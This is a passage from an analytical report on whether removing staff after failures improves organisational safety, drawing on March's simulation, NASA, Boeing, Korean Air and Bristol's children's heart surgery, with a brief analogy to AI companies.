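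An AI company could make the same mistake. Its leaders might believe that a model is safe if it passes their tests, so they fund more of those tests and treat reports that the deployed model behaves strangely as a customer support matter. A new leader who did not share that belief could assign someone to read the reports, but layoffs planned by the old leaders might remove the people who handle them.

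However, Facit is weak evidence for the general claim. Starbuck drew on case studies of organisations facing crises, and in *Organizational learning and unlearning* (2017) he still counts such studies as the most important contributions of four decades of research. These studies are unlikely to include companies whose managers changed their minds in time to avoid a crisis. A fair test also needs a comparison group, which one recovery does not provide.

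The sale also gave Facit a larger owner when the company was already doing about as badly as it could. Success was measured commercially, so Facit's new managers could learn from their order books within months that the old beliefs were wrong, whereas managers trying to prevent a rare accident may wait years to find out whether their beliefs are wrong.

In the 2017 article, Starbuck also describes unlearning as a demoralising and harmful stage that organisations enter after responding too slowly or weakly to a crisis.

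### What March's model adds

In *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, March (1991) explored how much turnover would help, using a computer model in which people and their organisation learn from each other.

Reality in the model is a list of 30 facts, each with the value 1 or −1, which nobody can observe directly. Each of 50 people has a belief about every fact: 1, −1, or 0 for no opinion. The organisation has a code, which is its official version of the truth, like a handbook. At the start the code is blank and people's beliefs are random, so the average person is right on one in three facts.

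In each period, people learn from the handbook. Where it has an opinion that differs from a person's own, the person adopts it with probability p₁. The handbook also learns from people, but only from those who are right about more facts than it is. Suppose that, among this better-informed group, k more people disagree with the handbook about some fact than agree with it. The handbook then changes its entry with probability

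1 − (1 − p₂)ᵏ.

If p₂ is 0.5 and k is 3, the probability is 87.5 per cent. The copying continues until everyone agrees, whether or not they are right.

March then let people leave and let reality change. The table gives the main results.

| Rate | What it sets | Effect of raising it |
|---|---|---|
| p₁ | How fast people adopt the handbook's beliefs | Agreement comes sooner, but the organisation usually ends up knowing less |
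| p₂ | How fast the handbook learns from better-informed people | Final knowledge rises if people learn slowly and falls if they learn fast |
| p₃ | Each person's chance of leaving in a period, to make way for a newcomer with random beliefs | The average person knows less, but the handbook can improve if people learn fast and turnover is moderate |
| p₄ | Each fact's chance of changing in a period | Knowledge falls at any given early stage |

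An organisation can improve its handbook only by learning from people who disagree with it. The faster everyone learns to conform, the sooner that improvement stops.

The last two rates give the clearing view its best formal support. March set p₄ at 0.02, giving each fact a 2 per cent chance of changing in any period. With no turnover, the handbook's accuracy rose for a while and then fell until it was no better than chance, because once everybody agreed, the organisation could not adjust to further changes. With 10 per cent turnover per period, it stayed moderately accurate.

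A smaller version, with ten people and ten facts, shows why a little turnover helps. The handbook is right about seven facts, and everybody has come to agree with it, so it stays at seven. One person leaves, and a newcomer arrives who knows four of the facts, including one that the handbook has wrong. The newcomer adopts the handbook's answers to the other nine questions but keeps the correct answer to that one, and is now right about eight. If p₂ is 0.5, the handbook has an even chance of gaining the correct answer in the next period. The other nine people can then learn it too.

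If half the staff leave every period, most newcomers leave before they can be useful. A newcomer with random beliefs has about a one in 300 chance of knowing more than the handbook on arrival, so most must first learn much of what the handbook has right.

The average stay is 1/p₃ periods, where p₃ is the turnover rate per period. With 10 per cent turnover, people stay ten periods on average, long enough for a slow learner (p₁ = 0.1) to adopt about 65 per cent of the handbook answers they initially disagreed with. With 50 per cent turnover, the average stay is two periods, and a slow learner adopts 19 per cent. In March's simulations, turnover harmed the handbook only when people learned slowly.

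In March's model, recruits know less on average than the people they replace, and the gains from turnover come from the recruits' diversity. March notes that turnover would do much less good if recruits already thought like the organisation. A board that replaces a dismissed executive with a like-minded colleague may therefore lose knowledge without gaining much from the change. *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, a later extension of the model, adds several features of real organisations and also finds that a low level of turnover helps, partly by offsetting the effects of fast learning.

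These results concern people leaving continually, while a sharp restructuring happens once. In March's model, a single purge could eventually improve the handbook, because the handbook survives and the newcomers bring many different answers. But in the small example, replacing all ten people would immediately cut the average person's knowledge from seven facts to between three and four. If the system kept running, its safety would depend on the newcomers while they learned.

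March's model also leaves out skills that take years to acquire. People in the model can copy any belief from the handbook in one period, but a test operator needs hundreds of hours at the wheel to learn to sense when a car is about to make a mistake. Heavy turnover should therefore do more damage in a real organisation than in the model.

The model also leaves out people's willingness to report errors. It automatically identifies the people who are right more often than the handbook, but in a real company those people have to speak up. If three people know that an entry is wrong and two are too afraid to say so, the chance of correcting it in the next period falls, in the model's terms, from 87.5 to 50 per cent. A purge might remove a mistaken belief at the top but leave the organisation slower to correct the next one.

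The model also weights every fact equally, so being wrong about a fault that can kill someone matters no more than being wrong about anything else.

### The risks of being new again

Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued in 1984 that reorganisation brings back the risks of being new. New organisations tend to fail more often than established ones, partly because their staff are still learning their roles and do not yet know whom to trust. On this theory, an organisation that changes its core features loses some of the reliability it gained with age. This is close to the loss view, except that reliability can fall even if nobody leaves.

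Hannan, Polos and Carroll (2002) argue in *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change Revisited I* that a change puts an organisation's survival at greater risk the more significant it is and the longer the reorganisation takes. One change also tends to set off others. For example, a company that merges two safety teams may then have to decide who investigates incidents and who can stop a release. These conclusions are derived from the theory's assumptions and still need testing.

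In *Resetting The Clock* (1993), Amburgey, Kelly and Barnett tested the basic idea on 1,011 Finnish newspaper organisations over 193 years. A change immediately raised a newspaper's hazard of failure (the risk of failing at a given moment if it had survived until then), but the extra risk declined over time. A change also made another change of the same type more likely, and this effect faded too.

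Newspapers that were already struggling may have been more likely to change, which would make change look more dangerous than it was. The outcome measured was also closure, which is a poor measure of safety because a company can sell a dangerous product for decades and stay open, or close without having hurt anybody. The pattern of risk rising after a change and then fading may still apply to safety.

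If it does, both views could be right about the same company at different times. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company expects 0.02 serious incidents a month, or about one every four years. Clearing out a bad practice permanently lowers this to 0.015, but the restructuring adds 0.02 in the first month, and this increase halves every three months. Over time the disruption causes nearly 0.1 extra incidents, while the improvement prevents 0.005 a month, so the company is worse off overall until the 20th month.

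Restructuring again after a year adds risk, because the disruption starts again. The company can reduce the risk by operating less during the first months, when the added risk is highest. A company that restarts at full scale soon after dismissing people would get most of the disruption and little of the benefit.

### When clearing should work

Together, these arguments suggest three conditions under which removing people should make an organisation safer. No study here tests all three together, and the best support for them comes from companies' finances and a simulation.

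For a removal to make an organisation safer, the fault should lie in the beliefs or incentives of identifiable people. After a failure, it is useful to ask who already knew about the danger. If engineers had warned of it and an executive overruled them, removing the executive may let the organisation use knowledge it already has, as Facit's new managers did. If nobody knew, dismissing someone does not by itself supply the missing knowledge.

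The case for removing people seems clearest when they broke rules deliberately. Some scholars describe such offenders as amoral calculators, who break a rule when the expected gain exceeds the expected penalty. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, Vaughan accepts that many violations may fit this description, but notes that researchers had little data on how people decide to commit them. Even where it fits, the organisation has to remove the incentive as well as the person. If an executive hid incidents to earn a bonus for launching on time, a successor with the same bonus has the same reason to hide them.

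Replacements also need relevant skills. Bristol's hospital hired a specialist children's heart surgeon, and Korean Air hired a flight-operations executive from another airline. Newcomers need enough authority to act on a fresh view before colleagues persuade them to accept the existing routines.

The last condition is that working-level expertise stays. A new leader can order staff to stop a bad practice, but needs experienced people to explain what it was for and what will break without it. This condition can clash with the first. In Vaughan's account of Challenger, engineers and managers together came to treat the warnings as normal, so the people with the most safety knowledge also shared the mistaken belief. Dismissing them would have removed the knowledge along with the belief. In such a case it may be safer to keep the staff, change the rule, for instance by restoring the original limit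 on hard braking, and have outsiders check whether staff follow it.

Experienced staff can help an organisation adjust after a reorganisation, as air traffic controllers did in a case that no accident had prompted. In January 2004, controllers from Manchester, New Hampshire, moved into a new radar centre with controllers from Boston. Vaughan, who studied the centre, reports that they struggled to hear one another across the larger room. The first two Manchester controllers to train on Boston's more complex airspace failed, and some senior controllers retired early. Managers, union representatives and controllers from both places then formed a group that rearranged the room and divided the airspace so that controllers could keep to the work they knew or train for harder sectors.

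Senior controllers taught the new arrangement by constantly correcting people on the job. Vaughan sums up their message as "This is the way we do it here". She had used almost exactly these words to describe how newcomers come to accept a dangerous practice.

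## What happened after accidents in aviation and spaceflight?

Airline and spaceflight crashes are hard to hide, and official investigators publish detailed accounts of the causes. Researchers can therefore follow an organisation from one accident to the next and check whether it became safer. The large studies that do this show how organisations learn from failure in general, but none separates organisations that restructured from those that kept their people and teams. The evidence on restructuring comes from the histories of individual organisations, and those of NASA, Boeing and Korean Air are among the best known.

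### What airlines learned from their accidents

*Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) covers 1,346 accidents and incidents at 310 American airlines between 1983 and 1997. An incident is an event that affected safety, or could have, without causing serious harm. Two coders read the official account of each event and sorted its causes into 23 categories, such as errors by pilots or maintenance crews.

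The researchers then measured how varied the causes were with the formula

variety = −Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of the causes that fall into category i. An event with a single cause scores 0. One with two mechanical faults and a pilot error scores 0.64, and one with a mechanical fault, a pilot error and a maintenance error scores 1.10. For each airline, the researchers combined the scores for the previous three years, giving the latest year the most weight.

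Airlines whose past accidents and incidents had more varied causes later had fewer accidents and incidents. An increase of one standard deviation in variety was associated with 0.88 fewer per 100,000 departures, compared with an average of about four. The analysis controlled for each airline's size, age and profits, and for the number and severity of its past accidents and incidents.

One executive gave the researchers an example of how variety among accidents might help. Within a year, a pilot at the airline took off without de-icing the plane, and a maintenance crew left covers off the engines, which lost their oil in flight. Because the accidents looked so different, managers searched for a common factor instead of dismissing the people responsible and considering both problems solved. They found that staff were rushing to keep departures on time.

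Haunschild and Sullivan share the Columbia investigators' concern that blaming one person stops the search for other causes. But their study has no data on dismissals, so this argument is an interpretation of their results. Airlines whose past accidents had varied causes later had fewer pilot errors, which fits the argument, but the pilots may just have learned more from a wider range of accidents.

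The benefit of variety also disappeared at the largest carriers. They seemed to improve with the whole industry's experience instead, perhaps because regulators pressed them harder or they had departments to analyse other airlines' accidents. Haunschild and Sullivan suggest that internal politics and divisions between departments hinder complex organisations from learning from complicated accidents.

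### Do organisations remember failures longer than successes?

Rockets fail far more often than airliners. *Making the Most of Failure*, in strategy+business, summarises Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai's 2010 study of more than 4,600 orbital launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. Organisations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later. After a year, they kept 89 per cent of what they had learned from a failure, but only 34 per cent of what they had learned from a success.

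These rates differ greatly from those in the shipyards and aircraft plants. Keeping 89 per cent for a year means losing about 1 per cent a month, compared with the 4 to 5 per cent that Benkard estimated at Lockheed. If the rates held steady, after five years a launch organisation would still have more than half of what it learned from a failure, but almost none of what it learned from a success. Safety knowledge may therefore last longer than production skill, at least when an organisation has had a failure it could not ignore. Madsen and Desai found that organisations learned little from near misses and small failures.

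Desai thought that managers often waste the opportunity to learn from failure. In the University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010), he said that they "may fire people or turn over the entire workforce" instead. Desai, who had studied half a century of launches, was stating the loss view, but the findings he reported compare failures with successes and do not show how organisations fared after firing people.

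*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* raises a more basic doubt about this kind of research. It lists the airline and launch studies among those that use a standard type of model, which predicts an organisation's next result from its past record. To test the model, the researchers simulated 1,000 attempts, each with a 1 per cent chance of failure regardless of earlier results. The model showed strong learning from failure, even though no learning was possible.

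The error comes from how the model counts past successes and failures. Between one failure and the next, the number of past failures stays the same while the number of past successes rises. Because each of these stretches ends in a failure by definition, the model links failures to an accumulation of successes and wrongly shows past failures preventing new ones. When the researchers repeated the exercise 1,000 times, the model correctly showed no effect less than 1 per cent of the time.

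When applied to American liver transplants, the model again showed learning from failure, but the effect was only about half as large as in random data. A better test, which compared each operation with the one before it at the same centre, found no sign of learning. If anything, a death within a day of surgery was more likely after another such death.

The researchers do not claim to have refuted the earlier studies, whose extra controls may reduce the problem. The doubt applies most directly to the launch study, which counted all past successes and failures. Haunschild and Sullivan used only the last three years, and their main result is about the variety of causes rather than the number of accidents. So the 89 per cent figure deserves less confidence than the finding about variety.

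A later study, *Take Your Time?* (Desai and Madsen, 2022), covered the launch industry's whole history from 1957 to 2017. Organisations generally learned more by launching more often, but after a recent failure they did better at a slower pace. This supports a slow restart, whether or not the organisation has replaced anybody.

### Attention to safety fades

Organisations may stop acting on a lesson even when it is still on record. Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015), in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, argue that a serious error shifts an organisation's attention towards safety and away from goals such as efficiency or innovation. This effect weakens over time and the other goals regain priority, which leads to another serious error.

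UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* describes a theory that researchers developed from NASA's two shuttle disasters and tested on 146 drug companies. Between 1997 and 2004, 48 of the companies had a serious error, such as having to withdraw a drug for safety reasons. Afterwards, these companies applied for fewer patents, but tested drugs more and published more articles on new clinical trials. This caution declined over time.

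Polidoro, one of the researchers, said that no company in the sample managed to focus equally on safety and its other goals. Patents and articles are indirect measures of attention, though, and a company might file fewer patents because it has less money after withdrawing a drug. The researchers built their theory from NASA's history, so that history cannot count as separate confirmation of it.

Liu and Triantis, in *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on "Serious" Errors*, turned the cycle into a simulation. An organisation's knowledge, K, rises while its attention to safety exceeds K and falls while attention is lower. The chance of an error is

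γ × [1 − 1/(1 + e^(−p(K − χ)))],

where γ is the highest possible chance, χ is a safety threshold and p sets how sharply the risk changes around it. At the threshold, the chance is half its maximum. If p is 1, it is 12 per cent of the maximum when knowledge is two units above the threshold, and 88 per cent when it is two units below. An error raises attention, which then fades until the next one. In the simulation, organisations that focus on safety have fewer errors and so learn less from failure. The model contains no new data, but it shows how the cycle could continue without anyone being dismissed.

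UT Austin News lists staff turnover, reorganisation and new leaders among the causes of forgetting, along with complacency and pressure from investors. A company that restructures after an accident may therefore look safer for a few years because everyone is paying attention, then get worse as that attention fades. Researchers who followed up after one or two years would wrongly credit the restructuring for the improvement, while those who followed up after ten might blame it for a decline that would have happened anyway.

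### NASA after Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets. A presidential commission led by William Rogers, a former secretary of state, faulted both the joint and NASA's managers. It found that managers at the Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the boosters, tended to keep safety problems to themselves. It recommended that NASA end this tendency, "whether by changes of personnel, organization, indoctrination or all three".

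The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) describes what NASA did next. NASA appointed new directors at its three human spaceflight centres, Marshall, Johnson and Kennedy. It moved control of the shuttle programme from Johnson, in Houston, to headquarters in Washington, and set up a safety office there. The commission had wanted this office to have "direct authority" over safety throughout the agency, but NASA did not grant it. Each centre kept its own safety staff, who reported to the centre's director.

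The redesigned shuttle returned to flight in September 1988 and flew 87 missions without losing a crew. The changes may have worked, but NASA could also have had that record with moderate luck and a shuttle that was still very dangerous. In 1989 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, estimated the shuttle's reliability at between 97 and 99 per cent. At 98 per cent, the chance of 87 safe flights in a row is 0.98⁸⁷, or about 17 per cent. In 2001 a senior NASA official told Congress that the agency had cut the risk by more than a factor of five, but the flight record could not confirm this.

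NASA began to undo some of the changes within three years of the first flight. Some people thought the agency had overreacted to the Rogers report and that its many layers of inspection had become bloated and expensive. In early 1991 NASA set out to save 3 to 5 per cent of the shuttle budget each year. Daniel Goldin, who became head of NASA in 1992, wanted to free engineers to work on the space station and Mars. The table shows how far the shuttle workforce fell.

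| Shuttle workforce | 1993 | 2002 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA staff at headquarters | 120 | 12 | 90% |
| NASA staff at Marshall | 874 | 337 | 61% |
| NASA staff at Kennedy | 1,373 | 615 | 55% |
| NASA staff at Johnson | 1,330 | 738 | 45% |
| Contractors | 26,310 | 15,744 | 40% |
| Everyone, including smaller sites | 30,091 | 17,462 | 42% |

NASA's total workforce shrank through retirements, ordinary departures and cash payments to people who agreed to leave. It also froze hiring for most of the decade, so few younger people arrived to learn from those who were leaving.

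The cuts changed who checked whose work. At Kennedy, a team of NASA engineers and a team of contractor engineers had prepared each shuttle and checked each other's work. In 1995 José Garcia, a senior engineer there, wrote to President Clinton that removing these checks was the biggest threat to crews since Challenger. The next year NASA gave one company, United Space Alliance, responsibility for much of the shuttle's operation, including some safety inspections that NASA staff had done.

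In 1996 Goldin also moved control of the programme back to Johnson. Bryan O'Connor, who ran it from headquarters, warned that this would restore the flawed structure that had existed before Challenger. He said he saw no reason to go back, since NASA had used the new structure for ten years without an accident, but he lost the argument and resigned.

NASA had evidence that the cuts were safe. A 1994 review by the National Academy of Public Administration found that the early cuts came mainly from greater efficiency, and NASA's own review concluded that another 5,900 jobs could be cut without compromising safety. NASA's outside safety panel disagreed and thought that those who considered the shuttle a mature vehicle were being complacent.

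After two close calls on a flight in July 1999, Goldin asked a team of experts to assess the programme. In March 2000 they reported that some important technical areas were "one-deep", meaning they depended on one person. They also wanted NASA's safety staff to become independent overseers again, because the cuts had reduced them to auditors. By then NASA had accepted that the cuts had gone too far. It ended the downsizing and announced it would hire several hundred people. In 2002 a new head of NASA, Sean O'Keefe, moved control of the programme back to headquarters, and O'Connor returned as head of safety.

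Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing another seven people. Foam from the fuel tank had struck its wing during launch. Earlier flights had lost foam without disaster, and managers had come to accept it, a further case of the normalisation of deviance. Engineers asked for images of the wing while Columbia was in orbit, but managers did not obtain them.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that several practices from before the Challenger accident had returned. Managers were again too relaxed about parts that did not behave as expected, they were under pressure to keep to a schedule, and the safety programme stayed silent. According to the Board's *The Accident's Organizational Causes*, NASA told investigators that any employee could stop an operation at the first hint of a problem. In practice, safety staff often accepted critical risks without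 evidence, even when they had the tools to assess them properly.

NASA's history supports both sides. The board described culture as a force that "persists through reorganizations and the departure of key personnel", which supports Vaughan's doubts about dismissal as a remedy. It also thought the later cuts had weakened the programme, but these began five years after Challenger and were meant to save money, so they were not a sharp restructuring in response to the accident. The engineers' requests for images show that some remaining staff could recognise the danger, but they lacked the authority to make managers act on it.

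The most durable lesson from Challenger was built into the redesigned booster joint, which worked on every later flight. Because the lesson was part of the hardware, it survived changes of staff. The broader lesson, to treat unexpected behaviour as a warning, depended on managers choosing to apply it each time.

Personnel changes could not fix some of the causes of the Columbia accident. *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight* quotes the board's formal list, which includes compromises in the shuttle's original design, years of tight budgets and the lack of an agreed national purpose for human spaceflight. The shuttle flew again in 2005. Some reviewers of the preparations wrote, in a document that SpaceRef published, that much of the workforce "got it" but that leadership failures had made the return slower and more expensive than necessary. NASA completed 22 more missions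 before retiring the shuttle in 2011, too few to show whether the second round of changes worked better than the first.

### Boeing after the 737 MAX crashes

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both cases, flight-control software responded to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the plane's nose down. Regulators grounded the aircraft, and the grounding in the United States lasted until November 2020.

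Boeing reorganised how it managed safety later in 2019. Its board formed a permanent safety committee, and the company created a Product and Services Safety organisation to investigate staff's concerns. Engineers began reporting to the chief engineer instead of to the heads of the businesses they worked in. In December the board dismissed the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg. His successor, David Calhoun, had sat on the board for ten years.

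The loss of experienced workers that followed had several causes, which popular accounts often treat as one. Boeing stopped building the MAX in January 2020 because of the grounding, but planned to keep the affected workers employed on other tasks. Spirit AeroSystems, its main fuselage supplier, did not have that option and announced 2,800 layoffs that month.

Boeing's own large cuts came after the pandemic stopped most air travel. In April 2020 Calhoun announced that the company would cut about a tenth of its staff through voluntary departures and layoffs. Its workforce fell from about 161,000 at the end of 2019 to 141,000 a year later. Airbus, whose aircraft were not grounded, also announced up to 15,000 job cuts that summer, so Boeing would probably have made large cuts even without the crashes. But the grounding had already weakened Boeing's finances and may have made its cuts larger.

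By the end of 2023 Boeing employed about 171,000 people, some 30,000 more than three years earlier. It had also hired replacements for those who left during that time. Even if it had lost no more experienced workers than Airbus, it had many newcomers to train.

On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 soon after it took off from Portland, Oregon. The panel, known as a door plug, filled an opening for an emergency exit that the airline did not need. Nobody died. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug the previous September so that others could repair damaged rivets, and had closed it without refitting the four bolts that held it in place. Nobody had filled in the form required for opening the plug, so no inspector knew to check the bolts.

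The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, published its final report in 2025. It attributed the accident to Boeing's failure to give factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight for removing parts. It also criticised the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the industry's regulator, for failing to make Boeing correct a recurring problem. Investigators found that only one of the 24 people on the factory's door team had ever opened a door plug, and that person was on holiday when the team opened this one.

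This case shows how much can depend on one person's presence. It looks like lost knowledge, but workers seldom needed to open a plug, so it doesn't show that more people knew how to do the job before 2020. The NTSB also found that for at least ten years Boeing had had trouble with its procedure for removing parts, so the weakness existed before the crashes, the pandemic and the new safety bodies. The departures may have made it worse, but the NTSB did not name them as the cause.

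The FAA had appointed an expert panel before the accident, and in February 2024 the panel reported on whether the new arrangements worked. Its members interviewed more than 250 people and found a disconnect between senior managers and other employees over safety. Many employees did not understand the company's several systems for reporting concerns, or doubted they could use them without retaliation.

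The panel also examined the Boeing employees who check designs on the FAA's behalf. Boeing had reorganised their management after the crashes, which the panel found had made it harder for other managers to interfere with their work. However, managers could still retaliate against them when deciding pay and whom to lay off first.

Boeing failed 33 of 89 checks when the FAA audited MAX production after the door-plug accident, the New York Times reported in March 2024. That suggests problems well beyond a single door. But without the same audit from 2018, nobody can tell whether the factory had become worse since the crashes.

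### Korean Air's recovery

Korean Air had one of the worst safety records of any large airline in the 1990s. In August 1997 one of its Boeing 747s hit a hill while approaching Guam, killing 228 people. One of its cargo planes crashed in Shanghai in April 1999, and another crashed near London's Stansted airport that December. Delta Air Lines stopped selling seats on Korean Air's flights, and the US military told its personnel not to use the airline.

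Korean Air changed its leaders, but the founding family kept control. The chairman, Cho Choong-hoon, resigned after the Shanghai crash, and his son took over. In 2000 the airline hired David Greenberg, an executive from Delta, to run flight operations. It brought in an American training company to retrain its pilots and put more emphasis on their command of English, the international language of air traffic control. It did not dismiss pilots en masse.

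Korean Air has not had a fatal accident in the two decades since. It did not write off another aircraft in an accident until 2022, when one ran off a runway in the Philippines and everyone survived. In *Outliers* (2008), the journalist Malcolm Gladwell puts the airline's rate of aircraft losses between 1988 and 1998 at 4.79 per million departures, about 17 times that of United Airlines. At that rate, a hypothetical airline making 100,000 flights a year would lose a plane about every two years, and its chance of going 20 years without a loss would be about 1 in 14,000. Even if bad luck had doubled the earlier rate, the chance would be below 1 per cent, so regression to the mean cannot explain the improvement.

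Gladwell's explanation, the best known, is that junior pilots were too deferential to contradict their captains, and that using English freed them from the ranks built into Korean forms of address. In his view, Greenberg succeeded because he recognised the importance of culture.

Official investigators found more complicated causes. For the Guam crash, the NTSB blamed the captain for flying the approach poorly and the other two crew members for failing to monitor and challenge him. It added that the captain was tired, that the airline had trained its crews inadequately and that the FAA had restricted a ground system that could have warned of the low approach. British investigators of the Stansted crash found that the captain's instrument misreported the plane's bank and that the first officer, whose instrument worked, did not speak up or take control. The investigators advised the airline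 to adapt imported training to Korean culture.

There is official evidence that junior crew failed to challenge their captains, and some support for the idea that culture mattered. There is much less evidence for the claim that English solved the problem. The blog *Ask a Korean!* argued in 2013 that Gladwell had quoted the Guam cockpit recording selectively and made the crew's conversation sound more deferential than it was.

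Other changes happened at the same time. In 2001 the FAA downgraded its rating of South Korea's aviation regulator, then restored it a few months later after the government made reforms. Flying was also becoming safer worldwide. Asiana, the country's other large airline, operated under the same regulator and in the same national culture, but had fatal accidents in 2011 and 2013. The comparison suggests that Korean Air's own measures helped, but two accidents at one other airline are weak evidence.

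### What separates these cases

| | Who left | What stayed | Authority of those responsible for safety | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA after 1986 | Centre directors and the managers involved; much of the workforce in later cuts | The redesigned joint and, at first, most engineers | A headquarters office without direct authority, which later cuts weakened | 87 missions without a loss, then Columbia |
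| Boeing after 2019 | The chief executive; many workers during the pandemic | The factory's old problem with removing parts | New safety bodies, but managers could still penalise the staff who checked designs | The door-plug accident, with no deaths |
| Korean Air after 1999 | The chairman | Most pilots, after retraining | An outside executive in charge of flight operations | No fatal accident in two decades |

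All three organisations removed leaders, so that alone does not explain the results. Unlike the other two, Korean Air kept most of its working-level staff and gave the newcomer, Greenberg, direct control over how pilots trained and flew. NASA's safety office could not overrule the centres, and Boeing's new bodies depended on reports from employees who were afraid to make them.

The safety function's authority seems to matter more than the number of people who left. NASA's safety office was weak from the start, years before the workforce cuts. O'Connor had more power, but it came from an arrangement that the head of NASA later reversed. None of the three cases shows what happens when an organisation loses its experienced staff but gives the safety function lasting authority.

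Korean Air also had an easier problem than NASA. Other airlines already flew the same aircraft safely, so Korean Air could hire someone with that experience and buy training that worked. NASA had no other shuttle operator to recruit from. An AI company whose system fails in a familiar way may be able to follow Korean Air's example, but if the failure is new, the people who understand it best may be those the company is considering dismissing.

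## What have hospitals gained and lost by replacing people or stopping programmes?

Like Korean Air, the children's heart unit at the Bristol Royal Infirmary in England recovered after it hired someone from a place that already did the work well. Bristol is the best-known medical case for the clearing view. Unlike the histories of Korean Air and NASA, it also has a comparison group, because ten other English centres performed the same operations over the same years and researchers could count the deaths at each.

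### Bristol replaces its surgeons

In 1984 the government made Bristol one of nine centres for heart surgery on babies under one. This included open-heart surgery, in which the surgeon stops the heart while a machine pumps the blood. The *Final Report* (2001) of the public inquiry into the Bristol Royal Infirmary (BRI) estimated that 30 to 35 more babies died there after open-heart surgery between 1991 and 1995 than would have at a typical English unit.

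The unit was badly organised. The cardiologists, who diagnose and treat heart disease without operating, worked at the children's hospital, while the surgeons operated several hundred yards away, down a steep hill. The surgeons also treated adults, and nobody outside the unit monitored its results. A few senior people held too much power, in what the inquiry called a "club culture", and staff who raised concerns struggled to be heard. The inquiry blamed the system more than individuals.

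The doctors had plenty of data on deaths, but they saw poor results as part of a learning curve and expected to improve. This resembles the normalisation of deviance that Vaughan described at NASA. *The Bristol Scandal and its Consequences* (Elliott, 2015), a lecture by a London heart surgeon who gave evidence to the inquiry, describes how a newcomer, the anaesthetist Stephen Bolsin, arrived in 1988 and noticed that operations took much longer than he was used to. Bolsin collected his own figures and showed them to colleagues, but the unit carried on for years. One of the surgeons, Janardan Dhasmana, performed 38 arterial switches, an operation for babies whose two main arteries are connected the wrong way round, and 20 of the children died.

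In January 1995 an 18-month-old boy died during a switch operation. According to the BRI Inquiry, the hospital then stopped almost all children's heart surgery until a new surgeon started. The Independent's *Medical Ethics* reports that the surgeon, Ash Pawade, started on 1 May. He had trained at a leading unit in Melbourne and operated only on children. The same year, the hospital moved the surgery to the children's hospital.

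The formal punishments came later. In 1998 the General Medical Council (GMC), which licenses British doctors, struck off the senior surgeon, James Wisheart, and the hospital's former chief executive. It also barred Dhasmana from operating on children for three years.

In *Paediatric cardiac surgical mortality in England after Bristol* (2004), Aylin, Bottle and colleagues used hospital records to count deaths in hospital within 30 days of open-heart surgery on babies under one. The figures below for the other centres are the paper's totals minus Bristol's.

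| Period | Bristol | Ten other centres | Oxford (one of the ten) |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1991 to March 1995 | 29% (41 of 143) | 11% (356 of 3,176) | 19% (23 of 122) |
| April 1996 to March 1999 | 5% (7 of 154) | 7% (152 of 2,270) | 14% (14 of 102) |
| April 1999 to March 2002 | 3% (5 of 195) | 4% (100 of 2,412) | 11% (11 of 104) |

Mortality fell at every centre, so Bristol's new staff cannot explain the whole improvement. But if Bristol's rate had fallen only in proportion to the rate at the other centres, about 47 babies would have died there in the last two periods, rather than the 12 who did.

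### Was it the new surgeon?

Regression to the mean probably explains little of this, because Bristol's mortality was roughly double that of other centres in five of the seven years from 1988 to 1994. A move to easier operations does not seem to explain it either, since Aylin and colleagues found no such shift across the English centres as a whole, and adjusting for type of operation made little difference to how the centres compared.

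When critics asked how they had allowed for differences between patients, Aylin, Jarman and Elliott (2004) replied in *Paediatric cardiac surgical mortality after Bristol* that their model adjusted for 11 types of operation. The records did not show how well each child's lungs or kidneys worked, so the children may still have differed in ways the model missed. Bristol's early records also lacked an outcome for 17 per cent of operations. Even if all those babies had survived, the unit's mortality would have been about 24 per cent.

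New techniques explain some of the fall. Hospitals across the country were appointing intensive-care specialists and getting better at ventilating babies after surgery. Other centres had these advantages too, but Bristol had fallen behind, so it had more to gain. Pawade's arrival may have helped partly because he already knew the newer methods.

The effects of the new surgeon and the new site are harder to separate, but Pawade also operated in the old theatres. BBC News' *Bristol*, an article based on an interview with him, reports that he performed 88 children's heart operations there and that only one child died. The article does not give the children's ages, but even among older children, who faced less risk than babies, about 5 per cent died nationally after open-heart surgery in the early 1990s. At that rate, about four of the 88 would have died, and the chance of no more than one death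 would have been about 6 per cent. This suggests that the surgeon made more difference than the building.

The previous surgeons' technique was not necessarily the only problem. The two outside experts who reviewed the unit in 1995 thought it "shortsighted" to blame surgical skill alone. Pawade also filled a new post, as a surgeon who worked only with children. The unit became busier, going from about 43 open-heart operations on babies a year to 66, which gave everybody more practice. It also began to publish its results, which no other British unit did at the time.

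Oxford is the closest we have to a comparison unit for Bristol. It had the second-highest mortality in the early 1990s, and the only change Aylin and colleagues mention there is that it stopped performing switch operations in May 2000. Oxford's mortality also fell, but more slowly than elsewhere. After adjustment for the type of operation, the odds of death there rose from 1.75 times the average in the first period to 4.14 times in the last. Oxford was a small unit with 11 deaths in the last period, and it may have treated sicker children, so the comparison only modestly supports the view that Bristol's changes worked.

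Bristol's improvement lasted. University Hospitals Bristol reported in *bristol children’s heart services now amongst the best* that it ranked third of 11 English centres for mortality between 2000 and 2008. But nursing shortages, which the inquiry had criticised among staff trained to care for children, returned. After two families complained in 2012, inspectors from the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which regulates English hospitals, found too few nurses on the children's heart ward. Survival after surgery between 2012 and 2015 was still comparable with that at other centres.

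### What Bristol lost

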